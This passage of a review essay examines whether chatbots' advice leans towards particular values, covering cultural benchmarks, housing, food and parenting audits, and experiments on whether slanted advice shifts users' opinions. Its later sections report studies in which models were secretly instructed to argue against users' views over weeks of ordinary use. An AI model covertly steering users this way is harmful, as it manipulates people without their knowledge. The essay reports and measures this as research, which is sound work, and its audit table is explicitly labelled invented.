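The models advised caution to the employee who wanted to challenge a manager, so deference to the user's wishes cannot explain all of their advice. In another dilemma, a doctor has recommended therapy and the family objects. Advising therapy would probably score as individualist, but it is also ordinary medical advice.

### Choosing between ten cultures

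Rahman and Salam (2026), in *CCD-Bench*, had models choose between culturally different answers instead of using survey figures. OpenAI's o3 model wrote ten one-sentence answers to each of 2,182 questions about family, work, health and other parts of life. Each answer followed the values of one group of countries, such as Nordic Europe or Southern Asia, without naming the group. The groups come from GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership in 62 societies. Reviewers checked that each answer would seem reasonable within its group, and the researchers balanced the order of the answers.

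Seventeen models chose the Nordic answers 20.2% of the time, compared with the 10% expected for each group if they had picked at random. Every model chose the Nordic answers more often than any other group's, and Claude 4 Sonnet chose them most often, at 30.6%. The Nordic share was largest on family questions, at 23.9%. The models chose answers for Eastern Europe and for the Middle East and North Africa less than 6% of the time each.

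Rahman and Salam conclude that the models have a Western-centred outlook. The other results are less consistent with this, since answers for Sub-Saharan Africa (11.5%) did about as well as those for English-speaking countries (11.3%). When the models explained their choices, the cultural dimension they cited most often was loyalty to one's family or group, a collectivist value.

Random choice is also a doubtful baseline. The Nordic answers were typically egalitarian and sought consensus, and advice such as "Talk it over until everyone can accept the plan" is safe in many situations. People in Cairo or Warsaw might choose it too. Nobody tested this by giving the ten answers to people from the ten groups of countries, so the Nordic lead may reflect the models' values, the general appeal of compromise or the way o3 wrote the answers.

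### How the method changes the ranking

Questionnaires can produce a very different ranking of values from forced choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard psychological questionnaire in which people rate how much they resemble someone with a particular value. Benevolence ranked near the top and achievement near the bottom. In Chen and colleagues' forced choices, benevolence and connection came last, behind achievement. The two studies define these values somewhat differently, but both tested GPT-4o.

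Huang and colleagues also gave the ten models 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts. Each option in a question represented a different value from a set of ten. In one post, a mother is upset that her three-year-old son's father plans to take him to a new girlfriend's house to play on a bouncy castle. She could insist on being consulted, propose a meeting, focus on the boy's fun or appeal to family traditions. The models' choices correlated only weakly with their questionnaire answers, at 0.32 on average. The correlation was also weak for people, at 0.41.

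The results also depend on whether a model may decline to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values in the abstract, then choose between actions in dilemmas about AI risk. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose in both tests, its two value rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. The researchers then let models answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions and left those answers out of the ranking. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7, presumably because only the stronger preferences remained.

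When models could decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some gave so few definite answers that there was little left to rank. A model that Chen and colleagues count as favouring growth might therefore have answered "it depends" to many of the same posts.

People who ask for advice usually receive several paragraphs, and longer answers can change the ranking of values again. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) tested small open models from five families, with seven to nine billion parameters. The models first chose an action in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. They then wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those they most agreed with. Nair and Wang ranked values in the short answers by which actions the models chose, and in the long answers by how early each value appeared.

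The rankings from short and long answers matched only weakly, and post-training improved the match only modestly. Part of the mismatch was noise, since one model, OLMo, ranked values differently when given the same prompt again. The two rankings also measure different things. For example, a model might recommend moving to the city but open its answer with the friends the user would leave behind. Rankings based on 5 arguments also differed from those based on 10 or 20, which were closer to each other.

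According to Jeripity Venkata's summary, an Anthropic study of 308,000 real conversations found that Claude expressed values in about 35% of exchanges, with an emphasis on personal autonomy. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites evidence that the values models express in real use depend on the task and partly mirror the user's own. A count of values in real conversations therefore reflects users' values as well as the model's.

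### Human answers to the same dilemmas

Huang and colleagues' study is one of the few that compares models directly with people. In it, 47 American adults each answered about 107 of the multiple-choice questions. Their average choices correlated with the models' at 0.99. The ten models' choices were also almost identical to one another, while correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

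This correlation is compatible with models favouring unusual values, because it compares only the pattern of choices and not the strength of the preferences. Suppose people choose three values 12%, 10% and 8% of the time, and a model chooses them 16%, 10% and 4% of the time. The correlation is 1, although the gap between the first and last values is 12 percentage points for the model and 4 for people. Huang and colleagues found that the models' scores were more extreme.

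The options may also have differed in quality. Proposing a meeting about the bouncy castle is probably better advice than insisting on parental rights, whatever values the adviser holds. If most people and most models choose the better option, their averages will match even if they would disagree on questions where the options are closer in quality.

Some of the variety among people is noise, so the contrast with uniform models also needs some caution. Each person saw each value only about 43 times, which leaves a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points, while most models answered all 15,000 questions. People who saw the same question twice gave the same answer only 69% of the time. Even so, someone who asks three friends will probably hear more varied advice than someone who asks three chatbots.

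*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compares the values that people and six models drew on when they could propose their own alternatives in dilemmas about giving advice, instead of choosing between two options. Care accounted for 10% of the human proposals and for between 8.7% and 13.3% of the models'. Cooperation accounted for 7.3% of the human proposals, and five of the six models used it more, with Llama 3.3 70B reaching 21.3%. So when models could suggest something new, they did not neglect other people in the way that Chen and colleagues' forced choices would suggest.

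Other comparisons between human and AI advice measure quality instead of values. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises a study by Howe and colleagues in which people rated ChatGPT's answers to 50 dilemmas from newspaper advice columns as more balanced, empathetic and helpful than the columnists' answers. Answers that are rated highly can still favour one value over others.

A sound test of values would give models and human advisers the same posts and the same instructions, and let both answer freely, including with "it depends". Several people would need to answer each post so that researchers could see where human advisers disagree. Bhatia and colleagues have already asked people to choose between the options in some of their dilemmas, which would be a useful start.

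The most informative posts would be those where about half the human advisers recommend the city and half the small town. The facts probably do not settle the choice in these posts, so 50% is a reasonable baseline. A model that recommends the city in 80% of them clearly leans towards it relative to the advisers. A model that recommends the city only in posts where most advisers also chose it may just be giving sensible advice.

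The result would still depend on who the advisers are. The posts that split career coaches in London evenly might not be the ones that split grandparents in Lagos, so researchers should report each group separately. Matching either group would be one possible standard of neutrality, but it would not show that the advice was good for the person who asked. Matching a national average has the same limitation. If most people in a country think married women should stay at home, that does not show whether a woman who loves her job would be happier without it.

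Judging the quality of advice takes separate evidence from identifying the values it favours. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) describes a study design in which teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and other people with experience of giving advice rated answers from AI and from Reddit without knowing which was which. Researchers could combine such ratings with a count of the values in each answer, then ask the people who asked for advice a year later what they chose and whether they regret it.

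## City living, diet and parenting as test cases

Each subject needs its own evidence, because a model could favour growth over connection across thousands of Reddit dilemmas and still be even-handed about flats and houses. Housing, food and parenting make useful test cases because research answers some of the questions people ask about them and leaves others open. A model that follows strong evidence is not biased for doing so, even if the answer suits one political side.

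### Where to live and how to travel

Some research on walkable areas is relevant to the couple's choice. *Zoning in American Cities* (2025) compares places by how closely their zoning resembles form-based codes, which regulate the shape of buildings and streets more than their use. Places whose zoning was closer to these codes tended to be more walkable and have shorter commutes. They also had slightly more multi-family housing, though that result was less precise. These are correlations, so they don't show that the rules shortened commutes. A chatbot can pass on such findings without taking sides, but the couple still has to decide whether a shorter commute is worth having two fewer rooms.

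People's views on density depend partly on their own situation. In a survey experiment described in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), 843 Americans judged a proposed affordable-housing development. When the site moved from two miles away to an eighth of a mile away, homeowners' support fell relative to renters' by 0.285 on the study's scale. This covers only part of the couple's problem, because the question was about building near people's homes, not where they wanted to live.

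Eight open models then answered as simulated residents. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest, with a gap of 0.242, but it did not reproduce the variety of views behind the average. In the other models, the gap was weaker, absent or reversed. An auditor who needs to know how real couples would choose therefore has to ask them.

In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) asked 31 models questions that were closer to everyday advice. They asked how many cars a person should own, how many kilometres they should drive and how many square metres they should live in, and about heating, flights and food. The models also answered 17 questions from a German survey of environmental attitudes, which 2,552 people had taken in 2024.

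Nineteen of the 31 models scored greener than the average German on both of the survey's scales, which measure emotional reactions and beliefs, and four scored lower on both. But 22 were within one standard deviation of the average, so many Germans hold similar views. Following any model's recommendations would reduce a person's carbon dioxide emissions, by between less than one tonne and about five tonnes a year. The actual saving would depend on how the person lives now.

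Some of this lean may come from evidence rather than values. Some survey statements are factual, such as that climate change threatens livelihoods in Germany, and a model could outscore the public on these just by being better informed. Others are about values, such as that everyone should be prepared to accept a lower standard of living for the environment's sake. The models did not overstate the damage from emissions. Most put the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide at 50 to 200 euros, below the German Environment Agency's estimate of 300.

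The study is a limited test of attitudes to city living. The user in its prompt lived in a two-person household in a large German city, where a small home and no car may simply be practical. The models could reply only with a number or a multiple-choice answer. The main result also combines the answers into one emissions figure, so a model could do well by recommending less meat without suggesting any change to homes or cars.

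Rafe and Das (2026), in *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, tested whether travel advice depends on who asks. They gave four small models questions about cycling and walking safety, public transport, driving in bad weather and congestion pricing, which charges drivers for using busy roads. The questions came from 12 imaginary users, who gave different ages, genders, races and home areas. Repeating each combination 30 times produced 5,760 answers. Answers varied most between users on congestion pricing, and contested topics produced up to 1.6 times as much variation as driving in bad weather.

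Some of this variation may be sensible tailoring, since a city driver and a rural teenager have different reasons to care about a congestion charge. Some may be chance, because answers about a complicated policy probably vary more anyway. The results do not show whether the answers favored or opposed cars, because the two judge models scored qualities such as caution and technical detail, not support for driving.

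The US Fair Housing Act forbids estate agents from steering buyers towards or away from areas because of their race. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to recommend five zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. The user said they were Black, Hispanic or white, or did not mention race. The researchers repeated each combination of user, city and request 20 times, collecting 20,160 data points.

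Some models favoured areas where more residents shared the user's race, even when the user stated no preferences. More models usually did so when the user stated preferences. When Chicago users made a family-oriented request, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directed Black users to majority-Black areas on the South Side, many of which scored low on a measure of income, employment and similar conditions. Other users mostly got areas on the North Side. In Houston, by contrast, models sometimes steered Black and Hispanic users away from areas where their own group was larger. All seven models are now old, so newer ones may behave differently.

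This study measures racial steering, but researchers could also use its data to look for a pro-city tilt. For users who gave neither their race nor any preferences, they could check whether the recommended areas were denser and more walkable than the rest of the city.

Other tests resemble the couple's question but don't show how a model would answer it. In *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025), models advise an employee on relocation, but all three options are cities. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) includes a prompt that asks the model to match two home buyers to two areas, one with features such as skyscrapers and the other with features such as farmland, so the model has little opportunity to recommend the city to both. If the couple uploaded photographs of the two streets, the images might introduce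 a further bias. *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (2026) warns that models' ratings of how safe or beautiful a place looks may carry cultural assumptions about what a city should be like.

There does not seem to be a good study of whether chatbots lean towards cities or suburbs when a user has no preference. Tam's lists of places to move show how a partisan push can change a model's recommendations, but not what it normally recommends.

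### What to eat

The environmental case against beef is fairly clear. *Generative AI enables human-centered design of sustainable plant-based foods* (2026) summarises research finding that beef generally does the most environmental harm of the common animal products. Global models suggest that eating fewer animal products could reduce emissions and early deaths. In a controlled trial, replacing meat with plant-based alternatives also improved several risk factors for heart disease. A chatbot is reporting evidence when it mentions these findings to someone who wants healthy or climate-friendly meals.

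The findings do not settle what people should eat. Flavour and texture are among the strongest influences on what people eat, and many plant-based products lack the juiciness people expect from meat. People also disagree about how much the environment should count. The German survey identified five groups, ranging from people who take part in environmental initiatives to people who reject environmental policies or partly deny climate change. People also disagree about whether it is wrong to kill animals for food, and emissions figures cannot resolve that disagreement.

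*Speciesism* means giving a being less moral weight because of its species. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested whether 17 models could recognise speciesist statements and whether they judged them morally wrong. The models averaged 86% on recognition, but the highest score for moral condemnation was 53.1%. An animal-rights campaigner might see this as a bias against animals, while a livestock farmer might think the models condemned too much. We can't tell from these scores which position would be neutral or what meals the models would recommend.

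Models may also behave differently when they carry out a task. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, had ten models act as travel agents and book an outing for a user who never mentioned animal welfare. Each of the 13 scenarios had six to eight options. In Seville, for example, the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. The researchers also swapped the prices and ratings and reversed the order of the options. Random choice would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did so 19% to 40% of the time.

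This does not show that the models were indifferent to animals, because the researchers deliberately made a harmful option the closest match to each request. An agent that only tried to give users what they asked for would also score below 65%. A fairer test would pair the bullfight with an equally close match that harmed no animals.

When the system prompt described a travel company that favoured outings good for people, animals and places, the models avoided exploitation 17 to 77 percentage points more often. An auditor of food advice should therefore record the chatbot's instructions.

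These results are weak evidence about food, because they differed greatly even between two outings. The models avoided the harmful option 83% of the time when it was swimming with dolphins in Hawaii, but only 1% of the time when it was a marine park in Orlando.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* offers a useful rule for researchers auditing recipes. If someone asks for a chicken recipe, mentioning an optional plant-based version does not count as steering, but replacing the chicken or adding an ethical stance on eating it does. The rule works less well when someone asks only for "something easy for dinner", because the model then has to choose the main ingredient. A chatbot that always suggested chicken would lean as strongly as one that always suggested lentils, though fewer people might notice.

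Counting the ingredients in several hundred replies would show which foods a chatbot suggests by default. Deciding what the default should be is harder, because a chatbot could match what people in the user's country usually cook and still suggest more meat than dietary guidelines recommend.

In *What can large language models do for sustainable food?* (2025), researchers used models to design lower-emission menus and asked 552 people how likely they were to visit the restaurant. The study tests what models can do on request, not what they suggest by default. None of these studies measures how often chatbots suggest meat to people who have expressed no preference.

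Factual errors about nutrition need a separate check. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a February 2025 audit of five chatbots that included ten questions on nutrition. The researchers wrote the questions to push the models towards misinformation, so ordinary users would probably see fewer poor answers.

### How to raise a child

Settled safety guidance mostly answers the question of how to lay a baby down to sleep. Consumer Reports summarizes the American Academy of Pediatrics' guidelines as putting the baby to sleep alone, on the back, in a firm, flat crib. About 3,700 American babies died in their sleep in 2022.

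In *Awareness Regarding an Infant's Sleep Environment and Safe Sleep Practices*, a survey of 451 Polish caregivers, 88.9% knew that babies can safely sleep on their backs, but 59.2% wrongly thought that sleeping on the side was safe. Whether side sleeping is safe is still a factual question when caregivers disagree about it, and a chatbot that presented both answers as equally good would put babies at risk.

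Advice on bed-sharing is more complicated, because some parents will do it anyway. The British guidance described in *Okay in theory* recommends a clear, flat sleep space in the parents' room for the first six months. It also suggests precautions for parents who share a bed, including a firm mattress with no pillows. It discourages bed-sharing if the baby was premature or had a low birth weight, or if the adults smoke, drink or use drugs. In Australia, *Caregiver lived experiences attempting to follow safe sleep recommendations* calls for practical, non-judgemental support for families who share a sleep space. Moon, Carlin and Hand (2022) set out the firmer American guidelines in *Sleep-Related Infant Deaths*, but say that individual circumstances may justify variations.

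Strict rules may influence few families. The American Academy of Pediatrics reports a survey of 106 caregivers in which only 8.3% had followed all the recommendations before their baby fell ill. So a chatbot that explains how to make bed-sharing less dangerous is not promoting it, if it also states the risks. Consumer Reports warns that AI search tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini can return mixed messages and unsafe images, but that warning does not establish how often chatbots themselves give unsafe advice.

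Facts and values are harder to separate when parents ask about discipline. Researchers can study whether spanking harms children, but not how much obedience is worth compared with independence. Political questionnaires often treat views on both questions as signs of ideology. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) lists test items that count it as right-wing to support spanking and left-wing to accept that children keep some secrets from their parents. A model that opposed spanking only because of research on its effects would still score further left on such a test.

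Parents ask chatbots about these matters. One parent in *Is it a Reliable Guide* asked how to put things right after shouting at a child. But in Lurie Children's *AI and Parenting*, a survey of 1,004 American parents in April 2026, 50% hesitated to rely on AI for discipline advice, compared with 38% for health or medical information. The survey measured trust in AI, not which kinds of discipline the parents favoured.

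In *Investigating the Quality of Chat Generative Pretrained Transformer's (ChatGPT) Parenting Advice*, Munzer, Jordan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 100 questions about common worries, using the model as it was in mid-2024. Reviewers recorded which of 15 features each answer contained and combined seven of them into a quality score from 0 to 7. Advice on screen media averaged 3.7, compared with 4.6 for mental health and 5.0 for smoking and vaping. The answers were mostly accurate, but they often described the benefits of an approach and seldom its risks. This imbalance would favour whichever approach the model mentioned. The quality score does not measure whether those approaches were strict or relaxed.

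None of these studies shows whether chatbots prefer strict or relaxed parenting, or at what age they would say a child can walk to a friend's house alone.

### Mothers and fathers

Chatbots may also give mothers and fathers different advice. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) reports that models can explain the same misconduct differently when the person's gender changes. *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on couples' conflicts, such as those over chores and cooking. Its bias scores for childcare ranged from 0.003 to 0.860 across models, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

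Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, studied a narrow case, the division of parenting time after a divorce under Czech law, which does not favour either gender. They wrote one scenario about Adam and Eve and another with the same facts about "Parent1" and "Parent2". They then gave one parent one of nine problems, such as depression, heavy drinking or violence. Four models answered every version 20 times, and 2,494 of the 2,880 replies contained a usable division of time. The table shows the average share of time for the parent with the problem:

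| Model | Adam | Parent1 | Eve | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 27% | 33% | 30% |
| GPT-5 nano | 31% | 33% | 35% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 | 38% | 39% | 41% | 42% |

Every model gave Eve more time than Adam, but the names explain only part of the gap. Eve and Parent2 had both taken parental leave, while Adam and Parent1 had not, and three models also gave Parent2 more time than Parent1. Comparing Eve with Parent2 is a better test of the effect of gender, and that gap is large only in Claude. Harašta and colleagues' figures show that Llama gave Eve slightly less than the neutral baseline, although they write that every model gave her more.

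Claude's result depends heavily on a few problems. If a parent had repeatedly harmed the other parent, Claude gave 30% of the parenting time to Parent2 but 68% to Eve. If a parent had repeatedly harmed the children, it gave Parent2 3% and Eve 67%. A name alone seems unlikely to have this effect, so the result needs checking.

One possible explanation is that Claude sometimes stated the two shares in the opposite order, so the script credited Eve with Adam's share. If Eve received 30%, Adam would get 70%, which is close to the 68%. The researchers did not keep the raw text of successful replies, so this is difficult to check. They describe the results as preliminary and have not yet tested them for statistical significance.

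Gender should not matter to the safety question, because a mother or father who repeatedly hurts the children is a danger to them. How two capable parents should divide their time is more open to dispute. Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024. A model that learned from older cases might predict more time for mothers than courts now give them.

### A worked audit of the flat and the house

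Researchers could fill the gap for housing with an audit based on the couple's question. They would write messages from 100 imaginary couples with different jobs, budgets and home towns, choosing cases where human advisers split about evenly between the flat and the house. Each message would contain the same number of facts in favour of each home.

The messages should read like real ones, because a model may adapt its answers to the person it assumes is testing it (*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*). Brazilek and colleagues wrote their requests in informal lower case with small grammar mistakes to make them look less like a test. The options should also stay the same across versions. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a test of racial bias that gives models a fixed list of neighbourhoods to choose from.

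Each couple's message would come in five versions, always in a new conversation. In the first, the couple have no preference. In two others, they say that they are leaning towards the flat or towards the house. Another describes the house before the flat. The last swaps the homes' main advantages, so that the flat has the two extra rooms and the house saves the hour of travel. These results are invented:

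| Version of the message | Flat | House | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 62 | 34 | 4 |
| Leaning towards the flat | 85 | 11 | 4 |
| Leaning towards the house | 41 | 55 | 4 |
| No preference, house described first | 57 | 39 | 4 |
| No preference, advantages swapped | 56 | 40 | 4 |

With no preference stated, the model recommended the flat in 62 of 100 replies. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives

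0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) = 0.62 ± 0.095

or about 52% to 72%. An even split falls just outside this range, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The couples' own preferences strongly affected the model's advice, but it still recommended the flat more often than the house, averaging 63% across the two versions with a stated preference. The model picked the flat five fewer times when the house was described first. With 100 replies per version, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points, so the order may have had no effect.

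When the advantages were swapped so that the house saved the hour of travel, the model still recommended the flat 56 times. If it had recommended the flat only because it valued the hour above two rooms, it should have switched to the house. Across the original and swapped versions, it chose the flat 59% of the time and the home that saved the hour 51% of the time. The model therefore seems to favour the flat or its neighbourhood more than the shorter travel time, although these numbers are too small to be sure.

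The researchers should also record which criteria each reply names, which home each criterion favours, what comes first and which home gets the caveats. Suppose every message lists four facts about access and four about space, but the replies mention access 310 times and space 190 times. The replies would then emphasise access more than the couples' messages did, even when they recommend the house.

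This coding has to be reliable. Rafe and Das measured agreement between their two judge models on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.42 for caution, but −0.11 for mentions of cost and −0.35 for technical detail. Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply mentions stairs, would probably work better than the 0-to-4 scores Rafe and Das used. People should check a sample of the coding without knowing which home the couple preferred.

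Repeated sampling can make the results look more certain than they are. The formula above assumes 100 independent replies, one for each couple. Suppose the researchers had instead used ten couples and collected ten replies for each. Replies to the same couple tend to be alike, and if the correlation between them were 0.3, the effective number of replies would be

100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 27

The interval would widen to about 44% to 80%, which includes an even split. Brazilek and colleagues' 156 observations per model have the same weakness because they come from only 13 scenarios. Repeated replies show only how consistently a model answers one couple, so testing whether the lean extends to other people requires new couples.

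Even a clear lean would not show what caused it. The 62 picks could come from a latent attitude to city living, but the model could also be tailoring its advice to a couple it assumes are young professionals, or following a company's instructions about the environment. The flats might also have a real advantage that the researchers overlooked. Researchers could test some of these explanations without looking inside the model, for example by stating the couple's ages or changing the instructions, but they would need the model's activations to test for the attitude.

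Researchers could run that test by steering an open model. They would first confirm that the model shows the same lean, then remove a city-living direction and rerun the audit to see whether the flat's share falls towards 50%. Random changes to the model would serve as a control.

This test needs more replies than the original audit. A fall from 62 to 51 picks out of 100 has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it could be due to chance. The researchers would need roughly 300 couples in each condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real fall of that size. The result would apply only to the open model they had steered, not to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

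## Whether tilted advice changes what people think and do

An audit can show that 62 of 100 replies recommend the flat, but not whether any couple moves into one as a result. Advice could affect four outcomes. The couple might come to say that walkable areas are better for families (a stated opinion), decide that friends in a similar position should take a flat (a judgement about a case), or sign the lease themselves (a choice with real stakes). If thousands of couples ask the same chatbot, their choices might also become more alike than if each couple had asked a different relative.

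Evidence about one outcome is a poor guide to the others, as the experiments on political framing showed.

### Judgements about a dilemma

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, ran an experiment three weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022. They asked the chatbot whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it argued for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others. They selected three answers on each side and showed one of the six to each of 1,851 Americans, who then judged one of two dilemmas. One was whether to switch a runaway trolley to another track, where it would kill one person instead of five. The other was whether to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path to stop it.

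In both dilemmas, people approved of the sacrifice more often after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it. In the bridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority view. Yet 80% of people said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. The judgements they said they would have made without it also differed according to which argument they had read. Because the researchers assigned the arguments at random, many people must have underestimated the advice's influence.

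The analysis covers only the 767 people who could later identify both their adviser and which side the advice took. People who remember advice may be the ones it influenced most, so the effect on all 1,851 participants was probably smaller. Every participant received advice, so the experiment cannot show how far either kind of advice moved people from where they started.

People do not follow every recommendation. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice also affected some non-moral decisions, but had no effect when it recommended taking a small reward immediately. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with a poor justification.

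### Opinions after talking to a slanted model

Most experiments on opinions use models that researchers have told to take a side. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) found that such a model could influence people who were only using it as a writing assistant, an effect the paper calls latent persuasion.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants used it to learn about two obscure political topics, one that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, and one that conservatives usually support. On the liberal topics, the conservative model moved members of both parties to the right. The odds of a larger rightward shift were about four times as high as with the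 neutral model. The liberal model raised support no more than the neutral one did, perhaps because the neutral model had already raised it.

Participants also played a mayor dividing a budget between four services, and could revise their division after discussing it with the model. The table shows the average change in each service's share, in percentage points, for people whose model leaned against their own party:

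| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The slanted models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different aspects of the budget, which is known as emphasis framing. The conservative model, for example, focused on citizens' safety. The budget was imaginary, though, and the models' slant was probably much stronger than an ordinary chatbot's because they were explicitly told to be partisan.

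Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether text affects readers' opinions when nobody has asked for it to be persuasive. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries, either from Wikipedia or by GPT-4o, about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia's summaries and 3.57 after GPT-4o's ordinary ones. It was 3.67 when the researchers had prompted GPT-4o to write from a liberal viewpoint and 3.36 when they had prompted it to write from a conservative one.

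The ordinary summaries therefore had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. Their effect was small, at 0.14 standard deviations, and was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. The summaries were compared with Wikipedia, which is not a neutral standard, so the gap might partly reflect how Wikipedia describes the two events.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found no such effect in conversation unless they told the model to argue for its side. They assigned 1,523 Americans to discuss policies on guns, immigration, policing and taxes with models for three minutes each, or to give an opinion without a conversation. For each topic, they chose models whose answers to survey questions leaned clearly left or right. When they told a model only to stay on topic, people's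 opinions moved 0.2 percentage points away from the model's side, a shift indistinguishable from zero. When they told it to argue for its side, opinions moved toward that side, by 10.6 points relative to the stay-on-topic result.

This null result rules out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. Judging by how their other results convert into percentage points, that threshold was about 4 points, and the data are still compatible with a small shift of about 1.4 points. The result also does not show that people resist a tilt, because the models may not have expressed one. The models' positions were measured with forced choices, and Pradhan and colleagues found that positions measured this way can have almost no effect on a model's replies.

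### Hidden argument over eight weeks

Months of use might have effects that a single conversation cannot show. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants kept an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

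Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with the hidden argument and 21 points with the open conversation. The 95% interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that measure could be zero.

The hidden argument had a smaller effect partly because it rarely came up. It appeared in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it. But even among people who received it because of the experiment, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

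Timing may also explain some of the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but someone might have read a hidden argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who could have encountered a hidden argument within a day of that survey, the effect was 0.099. These people were not a random group, so this is only weak evidence that the influence fades.

A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to the couple's situation. Before the main test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to be either positive or balanced about it. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. So an undisclosed slant can have a lasting effect when the conversation is about the slanted subject. The couple bring up housing themselves, so the 1-point result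 probably understates how much a tilted answer could influence them.

### Advice about people's own lives and money

People may also be more willing to follow advice they asked for than to accept a political argument that comes up while they are planning a trip. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The rate was above 60% even for high-stakes advice.

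These are self-reports, and the high rate after a chat about hobbies suggests that people readily say they followed advice. Some may also have followed advice to do what they already planned. The researchers did not vary which option the chatbot favoured, so they could not measure whether tilted advice would have led people towards a different one.

Some evidence suggests that talking to a chatbot can make people less sure of their plans. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues in which people reflected on their careers, either with a GPT-4o chatbot or by writing in an online journal. Those who used the chatbot ended up less committed to their career plans. This could be harmful, or it could mean that the chatbot asked useful questions.

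In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a real lottery for £97 and asked them to decide before the draw how much of any prize to give to a malaria charity. People who first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5 chose to give £25.8 on average, compared with £28.3 for those who discussed it with a fellow participant and £30.4 for those who discussed it with nobody. None of the differences was statistically significant, although people rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice.

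The experiment had 572 participants, 150 of them advisers, so the comparison is imprecise. The 95% interval for the AI group's donations relative to the group without advice runs from roughly £10 less to £1 more. The more important limitation is that the AI and human advisers recommended almost the same donation, averaging £36.7 and £35.9 respectively when they named a sum. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 directly for its own decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. That apparent preference largely disappeared when it advised someone with plans of their own, so the experiment could not test whether advice reflecting the preference would have changed donations.

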